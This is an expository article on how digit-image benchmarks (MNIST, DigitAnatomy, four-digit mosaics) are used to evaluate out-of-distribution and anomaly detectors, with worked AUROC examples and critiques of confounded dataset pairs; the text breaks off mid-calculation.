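# Digit-image benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection: what controlled shifts can and cannot show

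## Out-of-distribution detection and the reason for building tests from digits

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). The task exists because an ordinary classifier divides all its probability among a fixed list of classes, whatever the input, and so has no way to reject an input.

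A post office might read handwritten postcodes with a classifier trained on images of the digits 0 to 9. If the scanner passes it a handwritten capital B, all ten possible answers are wrong, and the classifier may well return 8 with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a number from the image, called the detector score, and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to send the image to a clerk. The classifier's own confidence can't be taken at face value. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%.

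Their classifier was trained on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, with a light digit on a dark background. Researchers often use three other datasets alongside it. Fashion-MNIST has the same format, but its ten classes are kinds of clothing and accessories, such as shirts, boots and bags. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of colour photographs of the digits on buildings, so it has the same ten classes as MNIST, but its images look very different.

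### Semantic and covariate shift

A distribution over labelled images splits into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The first is how often each image $x$ occurs, and the second is how likely each label $y$ is given that image.

Covariate shift changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write the new distribution as $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The image looks different, but its correct label stays the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the change from handwritten to typed characters as an example, since a typed 7 is still a 7.

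Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, usually the appearance of a class absent from training. Under semantic shift, $q(x)$ assigns probability to images whose true label lies outside the set of training labels $\mathcal{Y}$, such as the capital B. The classifier cannot predict the correct label for these images because its $p(y\mid x)$ covers only the labels in $\mathcal{Y}$. Li and colleagues also separate near-OOD images, which resemble the training images in some way, from far-OOD images, which differ more from them.

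Both shifts change $p(x)$, so a detector that measures only how unusual an image is will react to both a typed 7 and a B, and its score will not distinguish them. Applying the formula for covariate shift to a red 7 also requires assuming that colour does not matter to the label. MNIST contains no red digits, so its data do not determine $p(y\mid x)$ for a red 7, and the assumption is a judgement about the task. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the red 7 at all.

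### Four detector scores

In what follows a higher score means that the image looks more like the training data. Most detectors start from a trained classifier, which turns an image into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and then into probabilities through the softmax function. The maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the largest of these:

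$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The idea behind the method is that a classifier splits its probability more evenly when the input fits no class well. The method can work even when a classifier is 91% confident on pure noise, because a detector only needs to rank inputs, and genuine digits tend to score higher still. In 2025, Li and colleagues still described this simple method as competitive with the best, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

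The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define the energy of an image, with a temperature $T$ that is usually 1, as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

and use $-E(x)$ as the score. It is a smoothed version of the largest logit. At $T=1$ the two scores are closely related, since $\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x)$. The softmax score keeps the gaps between the logits and throws away their overall level, while the energy score keeps the level. Suppose that one image has logits (10, 4, 3) and another has (7, 1, 0). Both get a maximum softmax probability of 0.997, but their negative energies are 10.003 and 7.003.

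Liu and colleagues show this with real images. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN got nearly equal softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Adding a constant to all the logits of an image leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so it is less obvious why the level of the logits should track familiarity. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of ID images overall. This is plausible, but it guarantees nothing about images not used in training.

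Where the first two scores use the classifier's output, the Mahalanobis score uses its features, the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features spread around their class means. The score is

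$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Each class can be pictured as a cloud of points. The score is minus the squared distance from an image to the nearest cloud's centre, where multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives distance less weight in directions where the clouds are wide and more weight where they are thin. An image that the classifier confidently calls an 8 can still lie far from every 8 in the training set, and it would then get a low score.

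The fourth approach needs no classifier. It trains a generative model, which learns a density $p_\theta(x)$ over whole images, and uses $s_{\text{gen}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$ as the score, so images that are improbable under the model count as OOD. Such models sometimes assign OOD images higher scores than ID ones. Li and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds that whether $x$ is more likely to have come from somewhere else depends on the ratio $p(x\mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and the model supplies only the denominator. If ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow the same curve centred on 2, the value −3 is improbable under the ID curve. A perfect density model therefore flags it, although it is far more likely to be ID than OOD.

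### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results. Suppose that a detector has given these scores to ten images (the numbers are invented):

| Images | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Five OOD images | 0.96, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID image. We can compute it by counting how many of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of ID and OOD images are in the right order, with the ID image scoring higher. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than four, all except the one at 0.96, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80,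 compared with 0.5 for chance.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must drop to 0.60. Three of the five OOD images score above that (0.96, 0.80 and 0.70), so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

If the lowest-scoring ID image scored 0.85 instead of 0.60, AUROC would rise modestly, to 22/25 = 0.88, but FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. The two metrics can rank detectors differently because FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID images with the lowest scores, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images. In Liu and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set, switching from the softmax score to the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but made AUROC slightly worse, from 0.919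 to 0.910.

Some papers also report average precision. This ranks the images from most to least OOD-like, takes the fraction of images so far that are OOD at each OOD image, and averages those fractions. In the original table the fractions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, which average 0.835. Chance level is the share of OOD images in the test, which is one half here and lower when OOD images are rare.

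### What a pair of datasets leaves open

The usual test treats one dataset as ID and another as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel set this pattern in 2016. With MNIST's test digits as ID, their softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 against Omniglot (handwritten characters), 0.85 against notMNIST (characters in computer typefaces), 0.95 against black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and 0.90 and 0.99 against two kinds of random noise.

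A notMNIST letter differs from an MNIST digit in its class, but also in how even its edges are, since one is typed and the other handwritten, and in how much of the frame is bright. The images also come from another source and were cropped and rescaled with different software. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could produce the 0.85. Perhaps notMNIST was harder than black-and-white photographs because typed letters share more shapes with digits, but these results can't test that explanation because all the other differences are present too.

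The best-known case against such tests is *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020). It argues that a classifier should withstand a change of camera or image compression, while a change in the object's identity should be flagged. Which changes should be flagged depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes but irrelevant to one that recognises beds. A test that names no task and lets every property vary therefore gives credit for detecting differences that don't matter. It can even reward mistakes. The OOD set TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector for CIFAR-10 scores better if it flags a TinyImageNet frog as unfamiliar.

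Ahmed and Courville then built a simple detector that contains no information about shapes or objects. It is a mixture of three Gaussians, fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 one colour channel at a time, and it scores an image by its likelihood. Its average precision was 96.8% and 99.0% on two versions of TinyImageNet, 99.8% on a resized version of LSUN (a collection of scenes) and 99.2% on iSUN (also scenes). They judged this comparable to the published methods of the time. The detector did badly only on a cropped version of LSUN, with 58.1%. Those crops are mostly smooth patches of uniform colour, and an even simpler rule, thresholding the total strength of the edges in the image, reached about 87.5% on them.

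Next they kept the dataset fixed and changed only the class. They trained a classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, treated the tenth as OOD, and repeated this for each class in turn. The held-out class makes up a tenth of the test images, so guessing scores 10%. The Gaussian mixture averaged 11.17%. Maximum softmax probability averaged 34.9%, well above guessing but far below the nineties. Its score ranged from 49% for deer down to 14% for automobiles, which presumably scored low because trucks remained among the training classes.

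The Gaussian mixture proves that a detector can pass the dataset-pair tests without recognising anything, but not that the more elaborate detectors pass them that way. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that they might. They computed the Mahalanobis score at different depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10. For LSUN and TinyImageNet, the early layers, which respond mostly to edges, colour and texture, often separated ID from OOD better than the final features did. Lee and colleagues treated this as useful signal and combined the layers, but it should worry anyone who wants to detect new classes.

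The held-out-class figures are a better guide than the dataset pairs to how a detector handles inputs that differ from the training data in only one way. Such inputs are common in the applications Ahmed and Courville have in mind. For example, a naturalist might upload a photograph of an unrecorded species, taken with the same kind of phone and in the same kind of meadow as the photographs of known species. When an input differs in many ways, a detector needs to pick up only one of them, and it doesn't matter which. Ahmed and Courville grant that the dataset pairs have some value as a preliminary check.

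With photographs, though, holding out a class does not ensure that the detector responds to the class itself. In an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are small and mostly appear in somebody's hand, and that race cars mostly appear on race tracks. If the ringneck snake is held out, the detector may respond to the fingers instead. They advise curating data more carefully and repeating the test over many held-out classes, so that no single bias determines the result. These steps reduce the problem, but removing it requires controlling how the images are made.

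### One factor at a time

Suppose that a known program $g$ draws every test image as $x = g(s, c)$, where $s$ is the set of semantic factors, which define the correct label, and $c$ is the set of appearance factors, such as colour, background and drawing style. An experimenter can then change $s$ while holding $c$ fixed, or the reverse.

Research on OOD generalization, the related question of whether a model stays accurate under shift, has long relied on such recipes. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) retell a numerical example. A variable $A$ has variance $E^2$, where $E$ depends on the environment. The target is $Y = A + \text{noise}$, with noise of the same variance $E^2$, and a third variable is $B = Y + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $A$ gives a slope of 1 in every environment. Regressing $Y$ on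 $B$ gives a slope of $2E^2/(2E^2+1)$, which is 0.67 when $E = 1$ and 0.95 when $E = 3$. Someone who knows the recipe can tell from a changing slope that the predictor relied on $B$, but in found data with no known recipe, the same change could have many causes.

For OOD detection the recipe leads to a two-by-two table. Let a classifier learn the digits 0 to 8, always white on black:

| | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
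|---|---|---|
| **Familiar digit** | White 3 on black: ID | Red 3 on blue: covariate shift |
| **New digit** | White 9 on black: semantic shift | Red 9 on blue: both shifts |

Each of the other cells gets its own AUROC, computed with white images of familiar digits, such as 3, as the ID data. A detector that responds only to digit identity should score high on the white 9 and 0.5 on the red 3. One that responds only to appearance should show the opposite pattern. Both score high on the red 9, and so does a detector that responds to any change. MNIST against Fashion-MNIST also changes class and appearance together, so a high score on it is consistent with all three detectors.

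The other companion datasets fall elsewhere in the table. SVHN contains the same digits with a different appearance, so for a classifier trained on all of MNIST it is a covariate shift, even when a benchmark labels it OOD. EMNIST's letters are closest to the case of the white 9, but a handwritten O can be indistinguishable from a 0, and a detector should not be penalized for accepting it.

The two kinds of factor cannot always be varied separately, even in digits. A 1 has much less ink than an 8, so holding out the 1s changes the average brightness of the image along with the class. Ahmed and Courville's trivial baselines help catch this problem. If a detector that only measures brightness beats chance on a cell where appearance is supposed to be constant, then appearance also varies in that cell.

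### The sixes in MNIST

MNIST itself has a subtler leak. Its training and test images should be two random samples from one distribution, and researchers nearly always treat them that way, but tests run by Rabanser and colleagues flagged a shift between them. The researchers were comparing statistical tests for dataset shift, which check whether two whole sets of images come from the same distribution. They had included the original splits of several datasets on the assumption that these contained no shift.

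To find the cause, they trained a second classifier to tell MNIST's training images from its test images, and looked at the images it classified most confidently. Many were sixes. They subtracted the average test six from the average training six and saw that the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. They then compared the two sets of sixes with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, below their threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the usual 0.05 divided by MNIST's 784 pixels to correct for multiple comparisons.

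They judged the shift harmless, and for classification it is, since the slant of a six does not stop a network from reading it. The p-value is also weak evidence of the shift's size, because with thousands of sixes on one side and about a thousand on the other, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value. But the difference is real, and OOD detection needs a different standard of harm because a detector's purpose is to respond to differences between distributions.

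Composite images can make the shift easier to detect, because averaging over more digits reduces random variation but preserves a consistent bias. Suppose the shift moves a detector's score for a single digit by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is 0.53, barely above chance. If one image contains nine such digits and the detector averages over them, the shift stays the same while the random variation shrinks by a factor of three. The difference is then three tenths of a standard deviation, and the AUROC is 0.58.

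The rule for building a benchmark follows from a line of algebra. Let the ID test images use digits from a pool $A$ and the OOD test images use digits from a pool $B$, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average detector score. Then

$$\bar{s}(\text{ID},A) - \bar{s}(\text{OOD},B) = \big[\bar{s}(\text{ID},B) - \bar{s}(\text{OOD},B)\big] + \big[\bar{s}(\text{ID},A) - \bar{s}(\text{ID},B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the factor the researcher meant to change. The second is the effect of the pool, and it is zero when $A$ and $B$ are the same. So ID and OOD test images should come from the same pool of digits.

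That pool must also be separate from the training digits. If the ID test images reused training digits and the OOD images did not, a detector could succeed by recognising images that the network had memorised. When the new factor is a digit class, the ID and OOD images cannot share every digit, but they can share the same source, split and processing. A composite image can also keep all its other digits unchanged.

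A quick check is to run the benchmark without varying the intended factor. This means drawing two sets of 1,000 images independently from the same pool with the same ID recipe, labeling one of them OOD, and computing the AUROC. The AUROC should be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.013. A result of 0.56 would mean that something other than the intended factor separates the two sets.

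## Nine digits in a grid as a stand-in for anatomy

DigitAnatomy is a dataset of images that each contain nine MNIST digits in a three-by-three grid. An image counts as normal (ID) if the grid reads 1 to 9 in order, and as abnormal (OOD) if a digit is missing, out of order, flipped or replaced by a zero. *SQUID* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced the dataset together with a detector for chest X-rays, also called SQUID. The detector trains only on X-rays of healthy patients and then has to flag X-rays of unhealthy patients, a task known as unsupervised anomaly detection.

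The position and orientation of a structure in an X-ray help to show whether it is healthy, whereas in most photographs it doesn't matter where an object appears. Xiang and colleagues give three reasons for studying this with digits. First, the grid imitates chest X-rays, in which each structure has a fixed place and a similar shape from patient to patient. Second, anyone can see what is wrong with a grid of digits without the medical training needed to read an X-ray. Third, the researcher who builds an abnormal grid knows exactly what is wrong with it, while real examples of each kind of abnormality are hard to collect.

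One difference from anatomy is that each cell gets its handwritten digit independently, so only the order connects the cells. The organs in a chest belong to one body, so their sizes and shapes vary together.

### Building the grids

The published pseudocode loads 1,000 MNIST images of each digit and creates a blank canvas of three by three cells, each 28 by 28 pixels. For each position from 1 to 9, it picks one of five conditions at random and fills the cell to match. It then joins the cells into one image of 84 by 84 pixels. The table shows how each condition affects the centre cell, where a 5 belongs.

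| Condition | What goes into the cell | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A random handwritten 5 | Nothing |
| Missing | A blank square | A part: normal grids have no blank cells |
| Misordered | A random digit from 1 to 9, such as a 7 | The arrangement |
| Flipped | A 5 turned upside down | Usually a part |
| Zero | A random handwritten 0 | A part |

A missing digit might seem to be a fault in the arrangement, but a detector that looks at one cell at a time can catch it, because a blank square is itself unfamiliar. Misordering is the only condition designed to test compositional novelty, which means familiar parts in an arrangement or combination absent from training. (Photographs raise the same problem when they show familiar parts of objects in new combinations.)

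Anyone who rebuilds the dataset from this pseudocode has to correct the grid index and decide how to choose each cell's condition. The index is off by one, so as printed the 1 lands in the second cell and the 9 falls outside the grid. If all five conditions are equally likely at every position, only one grid in $5^9$ (about two million) is fully normal, and the average grid has about seven altered cells. Training images therefore need the condition fixed at normal. The difficulty of the test depends on how many cells the experimenter alters, so two groups could easily report "DigitAnatomy" results from very different tests.

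### Why pooling loses the order

Suppose that a detector gives each cell $p_i$ a number $a(p_i)$ for how unusual it looks, and then pools the nine numbers without regard to position:

$$S(x) = g\big(\{a(p_1), a(p_2), \dots, a(p_9)\}\big)$$

The function $g$ could be the average or the maximum. If we swap the 5 and the 7 in a normal grid, the set of cells stays the same, so the nine numbers stay the same and so does $S(x)$. This holds for any reordering $\pi$:

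$$S(p_{\pi(1)}, \dots, p_{\pi(9)}) = S(p_1, \dots, p_9)$$

Normal and reordered grids therefore have the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. A better $a(p)$ doesn't help, because even a perfect digit recogniser would find nine familiar digits in both.

The argument assumes that each number depends on only one cell. A patch that straddles two cells can contain the right half of a 4 and the left half of a 7, a combination that no normal grid contains. Features from deep networks often respond to an area larger than their nominal patch, so a real detector that pools patches may do slightly better than chance.

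The remedy is to use a separate function $a_i$ for each position, so that a 7 is unusual in the centre but not in the lower left corner. DigitAnatomy's misordered grids don't strictly require this, though. The pseudocode replaces the 5 with a digit from another image. If that digit is a 7, the grid has two 7s and no 5, which a detector could notice by counting digits without knowing their positions. One time in nine, the replacement is the correct digit, so a normal cell gets an abnormal label. A cleaner test would swap two cells within the same image, which keeps every handwritten digit and changes only the order.

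An older dataset, IR-MNIST, has no order to learn. *Anomaly Detection Using GANs for Visual Inspection in Noisy Training Data* (Kimura and Yanagihara, 2018) describes each image as an 11 by 11 grid of randomly chosen digits, with no 3s in the normal training images. A 3 is therefore a new part and is equally abnormal in every cell, so a detector can still recognize the anomaly if pooling discards its position.

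Having more cells also makes false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal digits, independently of each other, it raises at least one false alarm in 9% of nine-digit grids but in 70% of 121-digit puzzles. *AVID* (2018) reports an equal error rate of 21% for deciding whether an image contains a 3, over 1,000 test images. At that threshold, the detector misses 21% of the images with a 3 and falsely flags 21% of those without. For locating the 3s, the rate was 29%. Kimura and Yanagihara show only pictures of their result, and they trained on 50 abnormal images as well as 5,000 normal ones, so 3s were rare in their training data rather than absent.

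### When a flipped digit looks the same

The DigitAnatomy pseudocode flips a digit by reversing both its rows and its columns, which rotates it 180 degrees rather than mirroring it. A 1 written as a single stroke looks the same after this rotation, even if it slants, whereas mirroring would reverse the slant. An 8 changes little either way. A 6 turns into something close to a 9, and a 9 into something close to a 6, so flipping these digits amounts to misordering.

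A grid with a flipped 1 or 8 is labelled abnormal because of how it was made, but the flip may not be visible. Suppose that each abnormal grid has one flipped digit, that all nine positions are equally likely, and that flipped 1s and 8s are indistinguishable from normal ones. Even a perfect detector would then reach an AUROC of only 7/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89. Reporting results separately for each flipped digit would show whether a detector falls short of this limit.

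Whether a flip is a semantic shift depends on the application. For a machine that reads postcodes, an upside-down 7 is still a 7, so the shift is covariate. DigitAnatomy counts flips as abnormal because orientation matters in an X-ray. This is reasonable for its intended use, but it means a detector built to ignore rotation will fail on flips by design.

### What SQUID showed on digits and on X-rays

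SQUID has a memory queue with a separate section for each position in the image. It divides an image into patches and computes features for each one. During training it copies these features into the section for the patch's position, where new entries replace the oldest. At test time it replaces each patch's features with a blend of the most similar ones stored for that position. Another layer, the in-painting block, then refines each patch using the replacements for its neighbours, and a generator redraws the whole image. A discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from redrawn ones, provides the anomaly score.

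Xiang and colleagues compared the detectors' reconstructions of DigitAnatomy grids by eye. SQUID turned altered grids into nearly normal ones. f-AnoGAN produced much the same typical grid for every input, and Ganomaly produced nothing meaningful for abnormal grids. MemAE, which has a single memory for the whole image, reconstructed normal digits best but had trouble with missing and misordered ones. They reported no AUROC for any detector on this benchmark.

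These pictures show that SQUID learned which digit belongs where, but good redrawing doesn't guarantee good detection. The discriminator receives only the redrawn image, so if SQUID repairs an abnormal grid perfectly, nothing in that image justifies a high anomaly score. Xiang and colleagues expect abnormal inputs to produce unrealistic redrawings, but the digit pictures are impressive because the repairs look normal.

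The X-ray results are much stronger evidence. On ZhangLab, which contains X-rays of healthy patients and patients with pneumonia, SQUID reached an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.827 for the best of 13 other methods. On CheXpert, which covers twelve kinds of abnormality, it reached 0.781 against 0.698, although its results there varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.051).

Removing the separate memory for each position lowered the ZhangLab figure to 0.776, the largest drop from removing any single component. This fits the idea behind the grid, because pneumonia shows up as a pale area where a lung should be dark, and pale areas are normal elsewhere in the chest. But position alone was not enough. When Xiang and colleagues trained separate MemAE models for different regions of the image, the AUROC rose by only 0.005.

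The digits illustrate SQUID's design, but the evidence for it comes from the X-ray experiments. For example, replacing the memory queue with a memory matrix, whose entries the network learns instead of copying, lowered the AUROC on X-rays from 0.876 to 0.825. Xiang and colleagues also cited the digit pictures as evidence that the queue recovers normal patterns more faithfully than MemAE's matrix. But MemAE differs from SQUID in many ways, including its lack of separate memories for each position, so the digit comparison can't isolate the effect of the queue.

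Three years later, the same group replaced the queue with a learned matrix and removed a shortcut around the in-painting block. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present this simplified successor, SimSID, in *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. The AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.911 on ZhangLab and from 0.747 to 0.835 on COVIDx, a set of X-rays that includes COVID-19 cases. On CheXpert it rose only from 0.781 to 0.797, well within the variation between runs. Putting the queue back into SimSID lowered the ZhangLab figure to 0.867. The group's explanation is that a queue of limited size holds only some of the training features and so favours particular images.

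The queue therefore helped in SQUID and hurt in SimSID, so its value depends on the rest of the network. The digit images did not show this. They may still have been useful for showing that position matters, and SimSID does keep the separate memory for each position. But a toy dataset that illustrates a principle does not necessarily show which component implements it best. SimSID was tested only on X-rays, so we also don't know whether it would outperform SQUID on digits as it does on X-rays.

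### From digits to screws and breakfast boxes

The missing-digit scores came from *SAM-LAD* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which used both DigitAnatomy and an industrial dataset called MVTec LOCO. The MVTec LOCO images show five kinds of product, each with its own rules. For example, a bag of screws must contain two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw. A logical anomaly breaks a rule, such as a missing washer, while a structural anomaly is local damage, such as a scratch. A bag with a missing washer can look normal in every part, whereas a missing digit leaves a blank cell in the grid.

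The detector SAM-LAD cuts the objects out of an image and finds the two normal images most similar to it. It then matches objects across the images, with at most one match per object. On DigitAnatomy, its anomaly score comes only from the unmatched objects.

The table compares its results with those of other detectors. GLCF is designed for logical anomalies, and PatchCore compares local patches with a store of normal ones. Efe and Temizel (2026) measured the LOCO figure for PatchCore in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, and the X-ray figures come from Xiang and colleagues. All values are AUROC, and a dash marks a combination left out of this comparison.

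| Detector | DigitAnatomy | MVTec LOCO, logical anomalies | ZhangLab X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-LAD | 0.923 | 0.958 | – |
| GLCF | 0.786 | 0.824 | – |
| Ganomaly | 0.629 | – | 0.780 |
| PatchCore | 0.594 | 0.754 | – |
| SQUID | 0.557 | – | 0.876 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.543 | 0.659 | 0.755 |

SQUID easily beats Ganomaly on X-rays, but on the digit dataset made to illustrate SQUID, it scores below Ganomaly and barely above chance. The perfect-repair problem could explain this, but so could poor settings, since Peng and colleagues had to adapt a detector built for X-rays to digits. The four detectors with LOCO results, however, rank in the same order on digits and on products. The digits may therefore be a better stand-in for a list of parts than for chest anatomy, though four detectors are too few to be sure.

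PatchCore's score of 0.594 is too low for the pooling argument alone to explain. If the four anomalies were equally common, a detector that caught every missing, flipped and zero digit and guessed on misordered ones would score 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.875. Ambiguous flips would reduce this to about 0.82. PatchCore must also be failing to detect many new parts, perhaps because its features come from a network trained on photographs.

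SAM-LAD's score of 0.923 doesn't prove that it detects order either. It pairs objects largely by appearance, so if a 5 and a 7 trade places, both can still be matched. The swap could be detected only if the features retain some information about position. The second 7 that the pseudocode produces is easier to detect, because the normal image has only one 7 to pair it with. Peng and colleagues give a single figure for all anomalies. A separate figure for pure swaps would show whether SAM-LAD detects order.

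They also describe a failure on one LOCO product, a box of pushpins in which each compartment should hold exactly one pin. SAM-LAD missed compartments with two because the pins all look alike and it paired them incorrectly. Normal digit grids never repeat a digit, so they could not have revealed this failure.

### Darker images and smaller objects

DigitAnatomy changes the content of the grid but never the lighting or the camera position. Efe and Temizel tested how changes in lighting and camera position affect the detection of logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO. For each test image, they randomly chose one of seven conditions: no change, darkening by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinking the contents by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes breaks a product's rules. They treat logical anomalies as semantic shifts and changes in capture conditions as covariate shifts.

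CSAD, the best detector on unchanged images, fell from an AUROC of 0.977 to 0.681, and SALAD, the second-best existing method, fell from 0.964 to 0.623. LogSAD started lower, at 0.892, but ended above both, at 0.739. PatchCore fell from 0.754 to 0.657. At the strongest settings, CSAD and SALAD gave most normal products higher anomaly scores than the median for faulty products in unchanged images.

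The two detectors failed for different reasons. Most of CSAD's loss remained even when all the images in a test had the same lighting and size, so it had become worse at telling good products from faulty ones. Most of SALAD's loss appeared only when a test mixed conditions, because its scores moved up or down with the condition. A factory could recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's by setting a separate threshold for each condition.

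Efe and Temizel suspect that these detectors are fragile because they measure distance from normal images taken under a single set of conditions. They instead trained a classifier to separate normal images from synthetic rule violations made with an image editor. Although its training included no darkened or shrunken images, its score fell only from 0.932 to 0.925. They admit that this doesn't prove why the classifier is robust. The darkening and shrinking were also simulated, so real cameras may cause other problems.

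The same experiment would be easy to run on digits. SQUID would be an interesting detector to test because it has a separate memory for each position. Shrinking the grid by 15% moves the corner digits about four pixels inwards, both horizontally and vertically, which could affect its results. The test set could include darker or smaller versions of normal grids, labelled normal, and grids with two digits swapped, labelled abnormal.

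## Four-digit mosaics with one digit replaced

An altered cell in a DigitAnatomy grid counts as one fault wherever it is, but the effect of misreading a digit in a number depends on the digit's position. Misreading the first digit of 7,305 can change the number by thousands, while misreading the last changes it by less than ten. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) built an OOD test from four-digit numbers. The paper is mainly about the uncertainty of networks that predict a quantity instead of a class, and OOD detection is one of several tests they ran.

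Each ID image is a 64 by 64 pixel mosaic of four MNIST digits, which form a number when read left to right along the top row and then the bottom row. The network predicts this number as a single quantity, so it might output 7,298.4 for an image of 7,305.

Fishkov and colleagues made eight OOD sets. In four of them, they replaced all four quadrants with images from CIFAR-10, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST or a mixture of the three. In the other four, they replaced one quadrant with an EMNIST letter and kept MNIST digits in the other three. These four sets differ only in where the letter goes, so comparing them shows how much its position affects detection.

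### Ten networks and one score

Fishkov and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten small convolutional networks on the mosaics. Network $i$ outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, which describe a bell curve over possible numbers. The ensemble provides estimates of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a scrawl that could equally be a 4 or a 9, and more training data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the networks have not learned, and more data can reduce it.

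The measures of both come from scoring rules, which grade a predicted distribution against the true value. If the rule is squared error, the aleatoric measure, called the Bayes risk, is the average predicted variance. The epistemic measure, called the excess risk, is the average squared difference between the means of two networks. With $M = 10$ networks,

$$R_{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2, \qquad R_{\text{Exc}} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_j (\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 = 2\,\text{Var}(\mu_i)$$

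Suppose five networks predict 4,305 and the other five predict 9,305. Each network's mean is 2,500 away from the average, so the variance is 6,250,000 and the excess risk is 12,500,000. A higher excess risk means the image looks more OOD, the reverse of the detector scores defined earlier.

The table gives the AUROC of both measures.

| OOD images | Excess risk | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| All four quadrants from CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.832 |
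| All four from SVHN | 0.987 | 0.920 |
| All four from Fashion-MNIST | 0.966 | 0.805 |
| All four from a mixture of these | 0.979 | 0.852 |
| Letter in place of the first digit | 0.903 | 0.709 |
| Letter in place of the second digit | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Letter in place of the third digit | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| Letter in place of the fourth digit | 0.573 | 0.528 |

The excess risk does better on every set, which fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs raise epistemic uncertainty. It averages 0.82 over the eight sets, but its score on each set is either below 0.6 or above 0.9.

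The AUROC is highest for SVHN, even though its tiles also show digits. SVHN is a covariate shift, and a user whose network read house numbers correctly would not want to reject them. The high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the ensemble detects new classes.

Fishkov and colleagues conclude that detection weakens as the replaced digit becomes less significant. The sharp drop after the first digit is clear, but detection is roughly level across the other three. Their AUROCs differ by at most 0.016, with reported spreads of 0.012, 0.022 and 0.011, so their order is uncertain.

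### The place-value calculation

The cliff follows from how the four digits make up the number, $y = 1000a + 100b + 10c + d$. As an idealised calculation, suppose that each network reads the four digits separately and adds them up, and that the networks' readings of each digit vary independently with the same variance $s^2$. The variance of the predictions is then

$$\text{Var}(\mu) = 1{,}000{,}000\,s^2 + 10{,}000\,s^2 + 100\,s^2 + s^2$$

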